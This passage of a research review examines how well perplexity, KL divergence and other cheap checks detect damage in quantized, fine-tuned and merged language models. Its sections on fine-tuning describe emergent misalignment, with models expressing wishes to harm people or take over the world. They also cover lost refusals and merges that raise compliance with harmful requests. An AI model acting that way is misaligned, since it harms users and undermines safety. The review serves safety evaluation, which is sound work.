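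Other methods try to estimate the probability of a particular output more efficiently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling takes too much computation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies and periodically give more of the sampling budget to those that seem likely to end in the unwanted output, using the model's internal activations to help identify them. On safety-related tasks, their method gave more reliable estimates than direct sampling.

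These methods still require the evaluator to decide in advance which output to look for. To find out whether compression made that output more likely, the evaluator would also need estimates of its probability under both the original and the compressed model, precise enough to detect a difference.

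## Fine-tuned and merged models, where change is intended

People fine-tune or merge models because they want different behavior, so the original is no longer the standard for judging the result. A rise in perplexity may reflect only a new style, and a large distance from the original may mean that the training worked.

The three chat models in Wee and colleagues' study have perplexities 7% to 27% higher than the pre-trained models they came from, so an approval test with a 5% tolerance would have rejected them all.

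A developer can instead measure held-out loss, the average NLL on new-task examples that were left out of training. This avoids penalizing the model for learning the new style, but a lower held-out loss does not always mean better answers.

### Held-out loss and answer quality

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. Held-out loss started to worsen after one pass through the data, but they continued for 16 passes because further training still improved human preference ratings.

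Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing when they fine-tuned *LIMA*, a 65-billion-parameter model, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training went on, perplexity on held-out answers rose while the model's own answers got better, so they selected the final version by hand, using a small set of held-out prompts.

Growing confidence can raise a model's perplexity even as the model becomes less likely to give bad answers. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and half of the reference texts use each. Early in training, the model gives each good answer a probability of 0.30 and bad answers a total of 0.40. Later, it gives one good answer 0.85, the other 0.05 and bad answers a total of 0.10. The average negative log-likelihood of the reference answers rises from 1.20 to 1.58 nats, which raises perplexity by 46%. Over the same period, the chance of a bad answer falls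 from 40% to 10%.

More recent measurements confirm that tuning makes models much more confident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pre-trained models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy changed by at most three points, but calibration error rose from 2–7 points to 33–66 points. On GPQA's science questions, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

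Overconfidence raises perplexity, so this damage might show up in a perplexity test, but the test could not distinguish it from a harmless change of style. Nobody appears to have compared perplexity with calibration in the same tuned models. Hu and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues (2024) judged similar models by held-out perplexity and accuracy, without measuring calibration.

### Refusal after harmless training

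Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning a chat model, even on harmless examples, can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, found the same with newer models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and using software tools. Compliance with harmful requests rose in every combination of model and task.

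Task performance generally improved at the same time, so a test of the new skill would not have revealed the loss of refusals. Llama 3 also became worse at following explicit instructions, most of all after training on reasoning or medical conversations. Larger Qwen models lost fewer refusals than smaller ones, but larger Gemma models lost more.

I have found no study that compares refusal with perplexity or held-out loss after harmless fine-tuning, so I don't know how often a perplexity test would catch the lost refusals.

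### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code to separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if somebody betrayed their trust, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

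The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, showed it in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points lower after training on insecure code than on secure code in one run, and 4.4 points lower in the other.

The researchers also tested copies saved during training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy without a statistically significant difference in misalignment had learned 93% of the coding task on average. They conclude that stopping early avoids most of the problem. However, they had to test for misalignment to find those stopping points, because task progress alone would not have revealed them. The last such copy had learned the whole task in one DeepSeek run but only 75% of it in one Qwen run. A developer who stopped that Qwen run at 90% would already have had a misaligned model.

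Loss on the training task can be misleading. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice. In most cases, broad misalignment grew as loss on the narrow task fell, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest loss would often have chosen the most misaligned one. They also tried different learning-rate schedules for one model, but no run was clearly better behaved at a similar or lower loss. The paper's text calls the measure training loss, but one graph labels it evaluation loss, so it may not be strictly held-out loss.

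Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

None of this shows how perplexity on general text would have changed. A model could give a few hostile replies to open questions without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but nobody appears to have measured hostile replies and perplexity in the same models.

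Direct tests of broad misalignment also need care. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training quickly restores good behaviour, but most of this recovery disappeared once they controlled for reply length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, and found that the models differed when it measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. A single misalignment rate can therefore hide differences, as an average loss can.

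### Does distance from the original predict forgetting?

KL divergence might show how much a fine-tuned model has forgotten, though not whether it has learned the right thing. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and the tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. If this holds, the developer would not need to test every old ability.

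Their clearest evidence comes from a small network trained to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognize pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of change in its internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%.

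The task has many correct solutions because any even digit is a right answer for an even image. Suppose that for an even image, the original network gives the digits 4 and 8 probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.5. The nearest perfect solution keeps the ratio between 4 and 8 and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, at a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A network that always answers 8 for even images is just as accurate, but its divergence is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

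Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions closer to the original model, because it trains the model on its own outputs and makes the correct ones more likely. Supervised training can pull the model towards whichever answers the examples use. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised examples to keep divergence from the original model as low as possible, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of solution matters more than the training method.

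The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six older benchmarks. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, which explains 27% of the variation. The study compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of supervised training, one on the model's own correct answers and the other on answers from a larger model. Each cell below gives the KL divergence, then the average accuracy lost on other tasks in percentage points.

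| Model and training | Trained to follow instructions | Trained on general knowledge | Trained on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, own answers | 52.4, 6.9 | 39.3, 34.6 | 796.7, 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, larger model's answers | 61.1, 26.2 | 48.4, 28.9 | 1,254.7, 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning | 2.6, 1.6 | 4.1, 0.3 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, own answers | 25.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 14.0 | 896.1, 19.5 |
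| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, larger model's answers | 47.8, 6.2 | 9.2, 11.9 | 846.6, 29.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 1.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in all six comparisons. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with lower divergence had less forgetting in only two of the six.

No single threshold would work across these tasks either. Qwen lost 14 points with a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing with a divergence of 70.6. Part of the difference probably comes from answer length, since values in the hundreds are too large to be per-token averages.

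Averaging divergence per token did not solve the problem in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). Higher divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset in both models tested, but on BioASQ it often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. The reversal may be noise, since each correlation is based on only six results, but these findings do not support a general rule linking divergence to forgetting.

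KL divergence on the new task is therefore useful for comparing training runs, and an unexpectedly high value is a reason to test old abilities. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to approve a model. I have found no test of whether it predicts lost refusals or broad misalignment. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets among their old tasks but average the results with those from the other tasks. There is also reason to expect that changes in alignment will have little effect on the overall KL value. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch in which such changes made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

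### Merging collapse

A merged model should keep what each of its parents learned. Simply averaging eight parents keeps only an eighth of the change each went through in training. Other methods are meant to reduce conflicts between the parents' changes. TIES drops small changes and resolves differences in direction among the rest, while DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges those that remain.

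In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on eight short language tests and merged them with five methods, repeating this for eight base models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families. On average, the merged models lost between 13% and 66% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on five of the tests, in which each question has two possible answers.

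| Test | Fine-tuned parent | Simple average | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? (SST-2) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 89.9% | 88.1% | 47.7% |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 86.1% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WNLI) | 78.9% | 19.7% | 43.7% |

Some of these losses reflect a failure to answer properly more than lost knowledge. A score of zero on a test with two options suggests the model gave no valid answers. On QQP, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, probably because each merged model gave the same answer to every question.

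In a second experiment, the researchers merged 25 random groups of eight fine-tuned Mistral-7B models. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of its parents' scores. The choice of tasks mattered much more than the merging method. Merges failed most when the parents represented their inputs in incompatible ways. Conflicts between the parents' weight changes were a poor predictor of failure.

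The paper explains this with a lower limit on the error of a merge. If the parents' internal representations lie up to a distance Δ apart in d dimensions, it gives the smallest achievable squared error as

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

For two parents on a line, d is 1 and the limit is Δ²/4, because the best compromise is the midpoint, which is Δ/2 from each. When many parents are all equally far apart, the limit approaches Δ²/2.

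Cao and colleagues judged their merged models by accuracy and overlap with reference answers, not by perplexity. Their results show that merging often fails, but not whether a perplexity test would detect the failures.

### Perplexity beside benchmark scores

*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for merged models. The researchers merged a safety-trained model with a reasoning model, using their own method, also called ReasonAny, and six others. In the table, the mean covers nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the last figure in each cell is the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded.

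| Model | 7B: perplexity, mean, harmful | 14B: perplexity, mean, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 9.32, 50.9, 8% | 6.63, 65.1, 6% |
| Reasoning parent | 31.25, 64.9, 46% | 10.63, 78.4, 21% |
| Simple average | 45.56, 37.8, 31% | 6.41, 61.1, 10% |
| Task arithmetic | 25.96, 44.6, 40% | 6.05, 68.1, 9% |
| TIES | 2,420, 13.5, 2% | 6.75, 62.6, 56% |
| DARE | 505,970, 7.3, 0% | 6.31, 59.3, 3% |
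| FuseLLM | 44.31, 3.4, 1% | 6.12, 51.8, 29% |
| LED | 8.79, 44.1, 36% | 5.95, 63.9, 35% |
| ReasonAny | 9.32, 59.3, 8% | 6.08, 75.4, 3% |

Perplexity clearly shows that the 7B TIES and DARE models collapsed. It also shows that their safety scores are misleading, since the HarmBench classifier does not flag nonsense. The same was true of the heavily pruned models that Xu and colleagues tested. But perplexity misses the collapse of FuseLLM, which has slightly better perplexity than the simple average despite scoring 34 points lower.

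The 14B results are more worrying. The TIES model's perplexity is only 1.8% above the safety parent's, yet 56% of harmful requests succeeded, far more than with either parent. The FuseLLM model has a lower perplexity than both parents, but it solved only 19.5% of the HumanEval programming problems, while its parents solved 78.8% and 95.7%. A test that allowed perplexity up to 5% above the safety parent's would approve all seven 14B merges.

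In 16 of the 21 pairs of 7B merges, the merge with lower perplexity had the higher mean score. At 14B this held for only 12 of 21 pairs, which is little better than chance. The result of comparing a merge with a parent also depends on which parent is used. The 7B reasoning parent has a mean score 14 points higher than the safety parent, but its perplexity is more than three times as high.

These results need checking. The paper lists identical GSM8K and MATH scores for five of the competing methods whether they merged the 7B reasoning model with the safety model or with a biomedical one. Two different merges are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both tests. The paper also describes its measure as "model output word perplexity", so the figures may not be comparable with perplexity on WikiText.

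### Refusal without recognition

A merged model can keep one safety behaviour and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two with equal weights.

| Model | Harm rated correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
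|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Simple average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP (averages along a curve) | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

An evaluator who tested only refusal would approve all four merged models, even though they can no longer rate harm. Guessing among the four harm levels would score about 25%, so the merged models probably often failed to give a valid rating.

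The refusal training had used about 29 times as many examples, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer, so they dominated the merge. The two sets of changes did not point in opposite directions. When the researchers trained both models on 9,000 examples, three of the methods still produced models that rated no more than 10.5% of requests correctly. The model merged using DARE with TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The study covers one small model and does not report perplexity.

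### Merging back towards the parent

A developer can also merge a tuned model with the model it came from to undo some side effects of tuning. Hu and colleagues did this to restore calibration, and the table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B. The toxicity-safety score comes from ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, and higher scores are better.

| Share of tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Instruction following | Toxicity-safety score |
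|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pre-trained) | 42.4% | 2.4 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 26.5 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 70% | 43.2% | 35.2 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 43.0 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (tuned) | 39.8% | 53.3 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal mixture halves the calibration error and is more accurate than either parent, but it loses much of the ability to follow instructions. The 90% mixture keeps nearly all of that ability and lowers calibration error by ten points, but its safety score falls by 28 points, about two thirds of what tuning had gained.

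Hu and colleagues argue that such a merge adds no new risk, because it is no less safe than the pre-trained model that anyone can already download. But a developer who plans to replace the tuned model with the merge needs to know whether the merge is less safe than the tuned model.

Merging a fine-tuned model with its parent improves safety when the parent is the safer model. Farn and colleagues merged their fine-tuned models with the chat models they started from. Compliance with harmful requests often fell to nearly the level of the original chat models, while performance on the new task stayed the same or improved.

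Neither study compares these gains and losses with perplexity. Perplexity would probably improve as a developer mixed in more of the pre-trained model, even as the safety score fell.

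## Which cheap checks catch what perplexity misses

Perplexity is good for detecting ruined models, but a model can pass a perplexity test after losing refusals, rare facts or the ability to finish a long solution. An evaluator can add other checks with modest effort. Some use the same text as perplexity and need no labels, while others need questions, generated replies and a way to grade the replies.

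*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared the label-free measures with benchmark scores for 69 quantized models. All the measures detected badly damaged models, but none could rank the nearly intact ones. The table compares these measures with the other candidate checks, mostly using evidence from earlier sections.

| Check | What it needs | Cost | What it has caught | What it has missed |
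|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence | The original's probabilities on the same text | One pass per model, plus storage for the original's outputs | Small changes that barely move perplexity | Which of several nearly intact builds scores best |
| 99th-percentile KL divergence | The same | Nothing extra | Badly damaged builds | The same, and it can miss damage to fewer than 1% of tokens |
| Agreement on the first-choice token | The top token at each position | One pass per model | Changes at one position in 12 in a 4-bit Llama 3 8B | Whether the new choice is worse |
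| Flips | Questions with known answers | An ordinary accuracy test | Up to 13.6% changed answers behind a nearly stable score | Damage to abilities outside the test |
| Perplexity on text from the intended use | A sample of that text | One pass per model | Damage from 3-bit quantization in languages other than English | The collapse of Jha's randomly pruned coding model |
| Key-token perplexity (LongPPL) | Long documents and a third model to select tokens | Two passes by the selector and one per model | Differences in long-context ability between 26 matched models | Some rankings among those models |
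| Short retrieval probe | Generated lists of keys and values | Short prompts with one-token answers | A fall from 48% to 38% in a 4-bit Qwen3-8B whose perplexity rose 5.5% | Most of the factual loss in a 4-bit Qwen3-4B |
| Response length and loop rate | Full answers to long problems | High for reasoning models, but no grading | Loops on 44 of 120 problems in Jha's pruned 122B model | An 8B reasoning model's fall from 44% to 12% in mathematics |
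| Calibration error | Labelled questions and the model's probabilities | Nothing extra after an accuracy test | Sudden changes after the removal of attention layers | Lower accuracy that came with lower confidence |
| Paired refusal set | Harmful and harmless requests, and a judge | About an hour of GPU time per build in Kadadekar's study | Kaya's 10.3-point shift in a model whose perplexity rose 4% | A four-point difference, with only 150 prompts |

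The evidence for LongPPL comes from comparing different models, so we don't yet know how useful it is for approving a compressed copy of one model. The retrieval result for Qwen3-8B comes from Sathyanarayanan and Xu, who quantized only the weights, using AWQ.

### Ranking builds that are nearly intact

An evaluator often has to choose among builds that all work. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. The table shows how each measure correlated with the average benchmark score, for all builds and for those closest to the original by KL divergence.

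| Measure on WikiText | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, closest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| 99th-percentile KL divergence | −0.75 | −0.11 | −0.86 | −0.21 |
| Perplexity relative to the original | −0.68 | +0.09 | −0.87 | −0.25 |
| First-choice agreement | +0.70 | −0.04 | +0.86 | +0.25 |

Switching from perplexity to KL divergence, or from the mean to a high percentile, made almost no difference. Neither longer windows nor text closer to the benchmarks helped.

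The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Nikolić and colleagues defined the close group as the builds below the divergence at which the correlation stopped being significant, so the lack of correlation within the group is partly a result of how they chose it. With 17 builds, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with true values from about −0.5 to +0.5. Builds this similar may differ in score mainly by chance, which no measure could predict.

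KL divergence tracked how many answers changed. Among the closest builds, its correlation with the number of flips was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. But it could not show whether the changes were improvements. When exactly one of two builds solved a coding problem, it was the build with the lower divergence on that problem only 42% to 49% of the time. One build in each pair came from ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models. All four researchers belong to ByteShape, so an independent repeat would be useful.

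*G²PTQ* (2026), which introduces a quantization method, by contrast calls KL divergence more dependable than perplexity or question-answering accuracy. It cites Dutta and colleagues for a strong correlation between KL divergence and task accuracy, but the strong correlation they reported was between KL divergence and flips. Their result therefore supports using KL divergence to measure change rather than harm.

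### Choosing a limit for KL divergence

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible limit on KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Six models kept their original accuracy below this limit. Above it, accuracy fell sooner on mathematics and code than on retrieval. By llama.cpp's figures for Llama 3 8B, the 6-bit build is within the limit and the 4-bit build is at about three times the limit, so most 4-bit builds would probably need more testing.

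The paper also found that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as divergence grows from zero. An evaluator can therefore measure the divergence and accuracy loss of one build, then estimate a divergence limit for others. If a build with a divergence of 0.04 loses 2% of its accuracy, a tolerance of 0.5% implies a limit of about 0.01. The estimate holds only for the abilities the benchmark tests, and a small loss is hard to measure accurately.

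A limit from one model or text may not suit another. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. For a given model and text, the share of positions where the most likely token changes is roughly

share changed ≈ κ × √(mean KL divergence)

The factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a divergence of 0.03 could mean that anywhere from 2% to 10% of first choices changed. On arithmetic text, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so fewer choices change for the same average.

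Average total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, was close to the share of changed choices in nearly every case, with a median ratio of 1.05. Among pairs of builds from different models and texts whose shares differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked the two builds wrongly in 11% of cases and total variation in 1%. An evaluator who has both models can count the changed choices directly. Even then, changes at about 1% of positions may mean little, because a typical model in Felicio's study had exact ties for first place at 1.2% of positions.

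Rounding in the measuring software can also distort the KL divergence reported for nearly lossless builds. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that converting the models' outputs to BF16 before the calculation changed the reported divergence by 31% to 124%. For 3-bit and 4-bit versions, all methods that gave a finite result agreed to within 0.1%. The distortion matters most for an 8-bit null build, whose divergence an evaluator might use as a baseline. Calculating from the outputs at the precision in which the model produced them fixes the problem.

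### Probes for retrieval and stored facts

Short synthetic tests are easy to generate and grade, but their wording affects what they detect. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found this while improving a 4-bit Qwen3-4B. One of its layers has a width that a common rotation method cannot rotate all at once, so engineers rotate it in separate blocks, which leaves some outliers in place. Sathyanarayanan and Xu instead rotated the full width.

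The change had no clear effect on a retrieval probe made of random tokens. On the same kind of probe written with common English words, it raised accuracy from 61.9% to 71.5%. It also improved recall of facts from real documents by 8.7 points. An evaluator who relied on the random-token probe would have seen no reason to prefer the better build.

Optimizing for one check can also make another worse. Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained a rotation to reduce perplexity, which fell from 10.29 to 9.73 for the block-rotated Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on the random-token probe fell by 6.2 points, while the TriviaQA score rose by 2.6. They recommend reporting a closed-book question score alongside perplexity, because it takes little compute and directly tests for the facts that quantization tends to remove first.

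### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar tried to find a cheap sign that a quantized model had lost refusals. The screen, called the Refusal Template Stability Index, compares how the original and quantized models word their refusals. It uses four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening;
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals;
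- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, measured as entropy;
- the average length of a refusal in tokens.

A chat model often refuses in nearly the same words each time. In Kadadekar's data, models whose refusal rates fell also tended to use more varied openings and write longer refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

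The screen scales the size of each change to a value φ between 0 and 1, relative to the other builds in the study, and adds up the four values:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each feature's weight w is proportional to that feature's correlation with lost refusals. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk, and any other build goes on to a direct safety test.

Ten of the 45 quantized builds were dangerous, meaning that refusals fell by at least ten points while quality stayed stable or nearly so. The screen sent all ten on for testing and left 23 builds as low risk. The number of different openings, used alone, caught nine of the ten and also left 23 builds as low risk. The change in refusal rate caught eight, even though a fall in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous build. Kadadekar may have counted refusals differently for the check and the definition.

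The perfect result is weak evidence about performance on new models because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 builds. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but other versions of the omitted model remained in the data each time. Even without that problem, ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

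A much simpler rule, testing every build in AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K, would have worked about as well. All ten dangerous builds used one of these four formats, the last two of which are the smallest llama.cpp formats in the study. The rule would therefore also have caught all ten, and it would have left 22 builds as low risk. It was also derived from the results, but it means the wording features may have added little information beyond the format's name.

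The screen also saves little work. The evaluator must already have the models' replies to harmful requests, and Kadadekar advises recalibrating it for larger models or different prompts, which requires builds whose refusal losses are already known. The direct tests did not take long. Generating replies took 35 GPU-hours for 51 versions, or about 41 minutes each, and judging them took another 18 minutes each. These were small models, but someone approving a single build would usually do better to grade its refusals directly.

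### Measurements inside the model

Kadadekar also tested four internal measurements on the AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals. Three did not separate dangerous builds from the others: the change in entropy at the first token (p = 0.61), the direction in the activations that controls refusal (p = 0.61), and changes in calibration (p of at least 0.79). Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was equally true of harmless builds. The study gives no reason to use any of these measurements as a gate, though with only 11 quantized builds, seven of them dangerous, it could have missed a moderately useful signal.

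Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, examined the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that researchers use to interpret models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantized models, applied the same autoencoder to both, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

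In Gemma-2-2B, 7-bit quantization improved perplexity by 5.6%, but 18.7% of features did not survive. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% and 48.7% of features did not survive. Pruning to a similar perplexity left 61.4% of features below the survival threshold, so models with nearly the same perplexity can differ considerably in their internal features.

Duan's perplexity figures for Gemma should be read with caution. Duan measured a perplexity of 459 for the unmodified model on short separate windows and 46 on overlapping ones, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model. Sathyanarayanan and Xu included a start-of-text marker in every window, and a missing marker may explain Duan's higher values. The smaller Pythia-70M showed a more ordinary pattern: its perplexity rose by 14.7% at 6 bits, and 37.6% of its features did not survive.

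A feature whose correlation falls below 0.9 may still work. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's features fell below 0.5, and Duan did not test whether the changes affected behaviour. The result matters mainly to people who monitor or steer a model through such features, because a monitor built on the original model needs retesting on the quantized copy.

The crest factor has a clearer link to behaviour, but only for models with quantized activations. It is the largest absolute value in a layer's input divided by the input's root mean square. If an input has 999 values of 1 and one of 30, its root mean square is 1.38 and its crest factor is about 22. 4-bit quantization without clipping would round all 999 smaller values to zero.

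In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's study, fully rotated inputs had crest factors of about 4, while unrotated inputs had average crest factors from 7 to 47. Their comparison of block and full-width rotation suggests that crest factor can predict where a better rotation would help.

| Model | Crest factor, blocks | Crest factor, full width | TriviaQA loss, blocks (points) | TriviaQA loss, full width (points) |
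|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.1 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The difference for the smallest model is within noise. Three models are too few to set a threshold, and the crest factor did not predict which unrotated models would be unusually bad at recalling facts from their context. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same crest factor in the most extreme layer input, 28 and 27, but only Qwen was unusually bad at recall. Other tests are still needed when the crest factor is normal, though a high value is a reason to inspect the quantizer.

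### How many prompts a test needs

Since no cheap measurement reliably replaces direct tests, the evaluator needs to know how large those tests must be. The formula from Zhuang and colleagues, rearranged, gives the number of prompts m for a paired test:

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ρ / δ² = 7.84 × ρ / δ²

Here ρ is the churn and δ is the shift to detect. The significance level (two-sided 5%) and power (80%) are the same as before. With 10% churn, detecting a shift of five percentage points takes 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 314 prompts, and detecting a shift of three points takes 871.

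Churn of 10% is optimistic for a 4-bit build. In Kaya's tests with a reply already begun, churn was 8% for one model and about 18% for the other two. The last column of this table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of showing that a build with no real shift is within five points of the original. The formula for that column uses 8.56 instead of 7.84 because the whole 90% confidence interval has to fit inside the five-point margin.

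| Churn | Detect a 5-point shift | Detect a 3-point shift | Confirm a shift within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 440 | 170 |
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 340 |
| 18% | 560 | 1,570 | 620 |

A small test can be too imprecise to show whether two builds differ. Kaya's early comparison of two builds on 150 prompts gave a difference of −4.0 points, with a 95% interval from −9.3 to +1.3, so Kaya had to rerun it on all 562 prompts.

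Evaluators can save computation by using prompts on which the original model's decision is close. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies, and compared the original's margin on each decision with the typical size of the quantization noise. In 30 combinations of model and method, 89% to 100% of flips occurred where the margin was less than twice the noise. Margins predicted flips less well for chat models acting as judges. For one quantized judge, the predicted flip rate was 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%, and some flips occurred where the margin was three to five times the noise, so it is safer to include some prompts with large margins too.

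Shifts measured on undecided prompts also need to be rescaled to the full set. If 400 of 1,000 prompts are undecided and account for nearly all the label changes, a net shift of 20 labels is five percentage points on those 400 but two points overall.

If a rare behaviour occurs once in 1,000 replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 replies. Finding out whether compression has doubled that rate takes about 23,500 replies from each model for 80% power.

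### A staged gate

These results suggest a sequence that rejects broken builds early and leaves the expensive tests for the rest:

1. Fix the exact weights, cache format, software and chat template, and choose the largest acceptable loss for each test before seeing any results.
2. Measure perplexity and first-choice agreement on WikiText-2 and on text from the intended use. Reject the build if either perplexity rises by more than 10%, but do not approve anything at this step.
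3. Give the original, an 8-bit null build and the candidate several hundred questions from the intended use. Let each write full answers, and record flips, answer lengths and unfinished answers.
4. If users will supply long documents, test retrieval at the longest length they will use, with naturally worded questions.
5. Compare refusals on harmful and harmless requests.
6. If a program relies on the model's confidence, set its thresholds again using labelled questions.
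7. Release the build to a small share of users first, and watch for rare failures.

Good evidence supports using perplexity to reject ruined models, but the 10% limit is a judgement. Given Jha's results, a programmer who has pruned a model for coding may want to ignore its perplexity on general text. Direct evidence also supports testing the intended task with full answers, because compressed models have lost calculation and coding ability and perplexity did not reveal the loss. The evidence for long-input tests is slightly less direct, because the main study of quantized models at 128,000 tokens did not measure perplexity.

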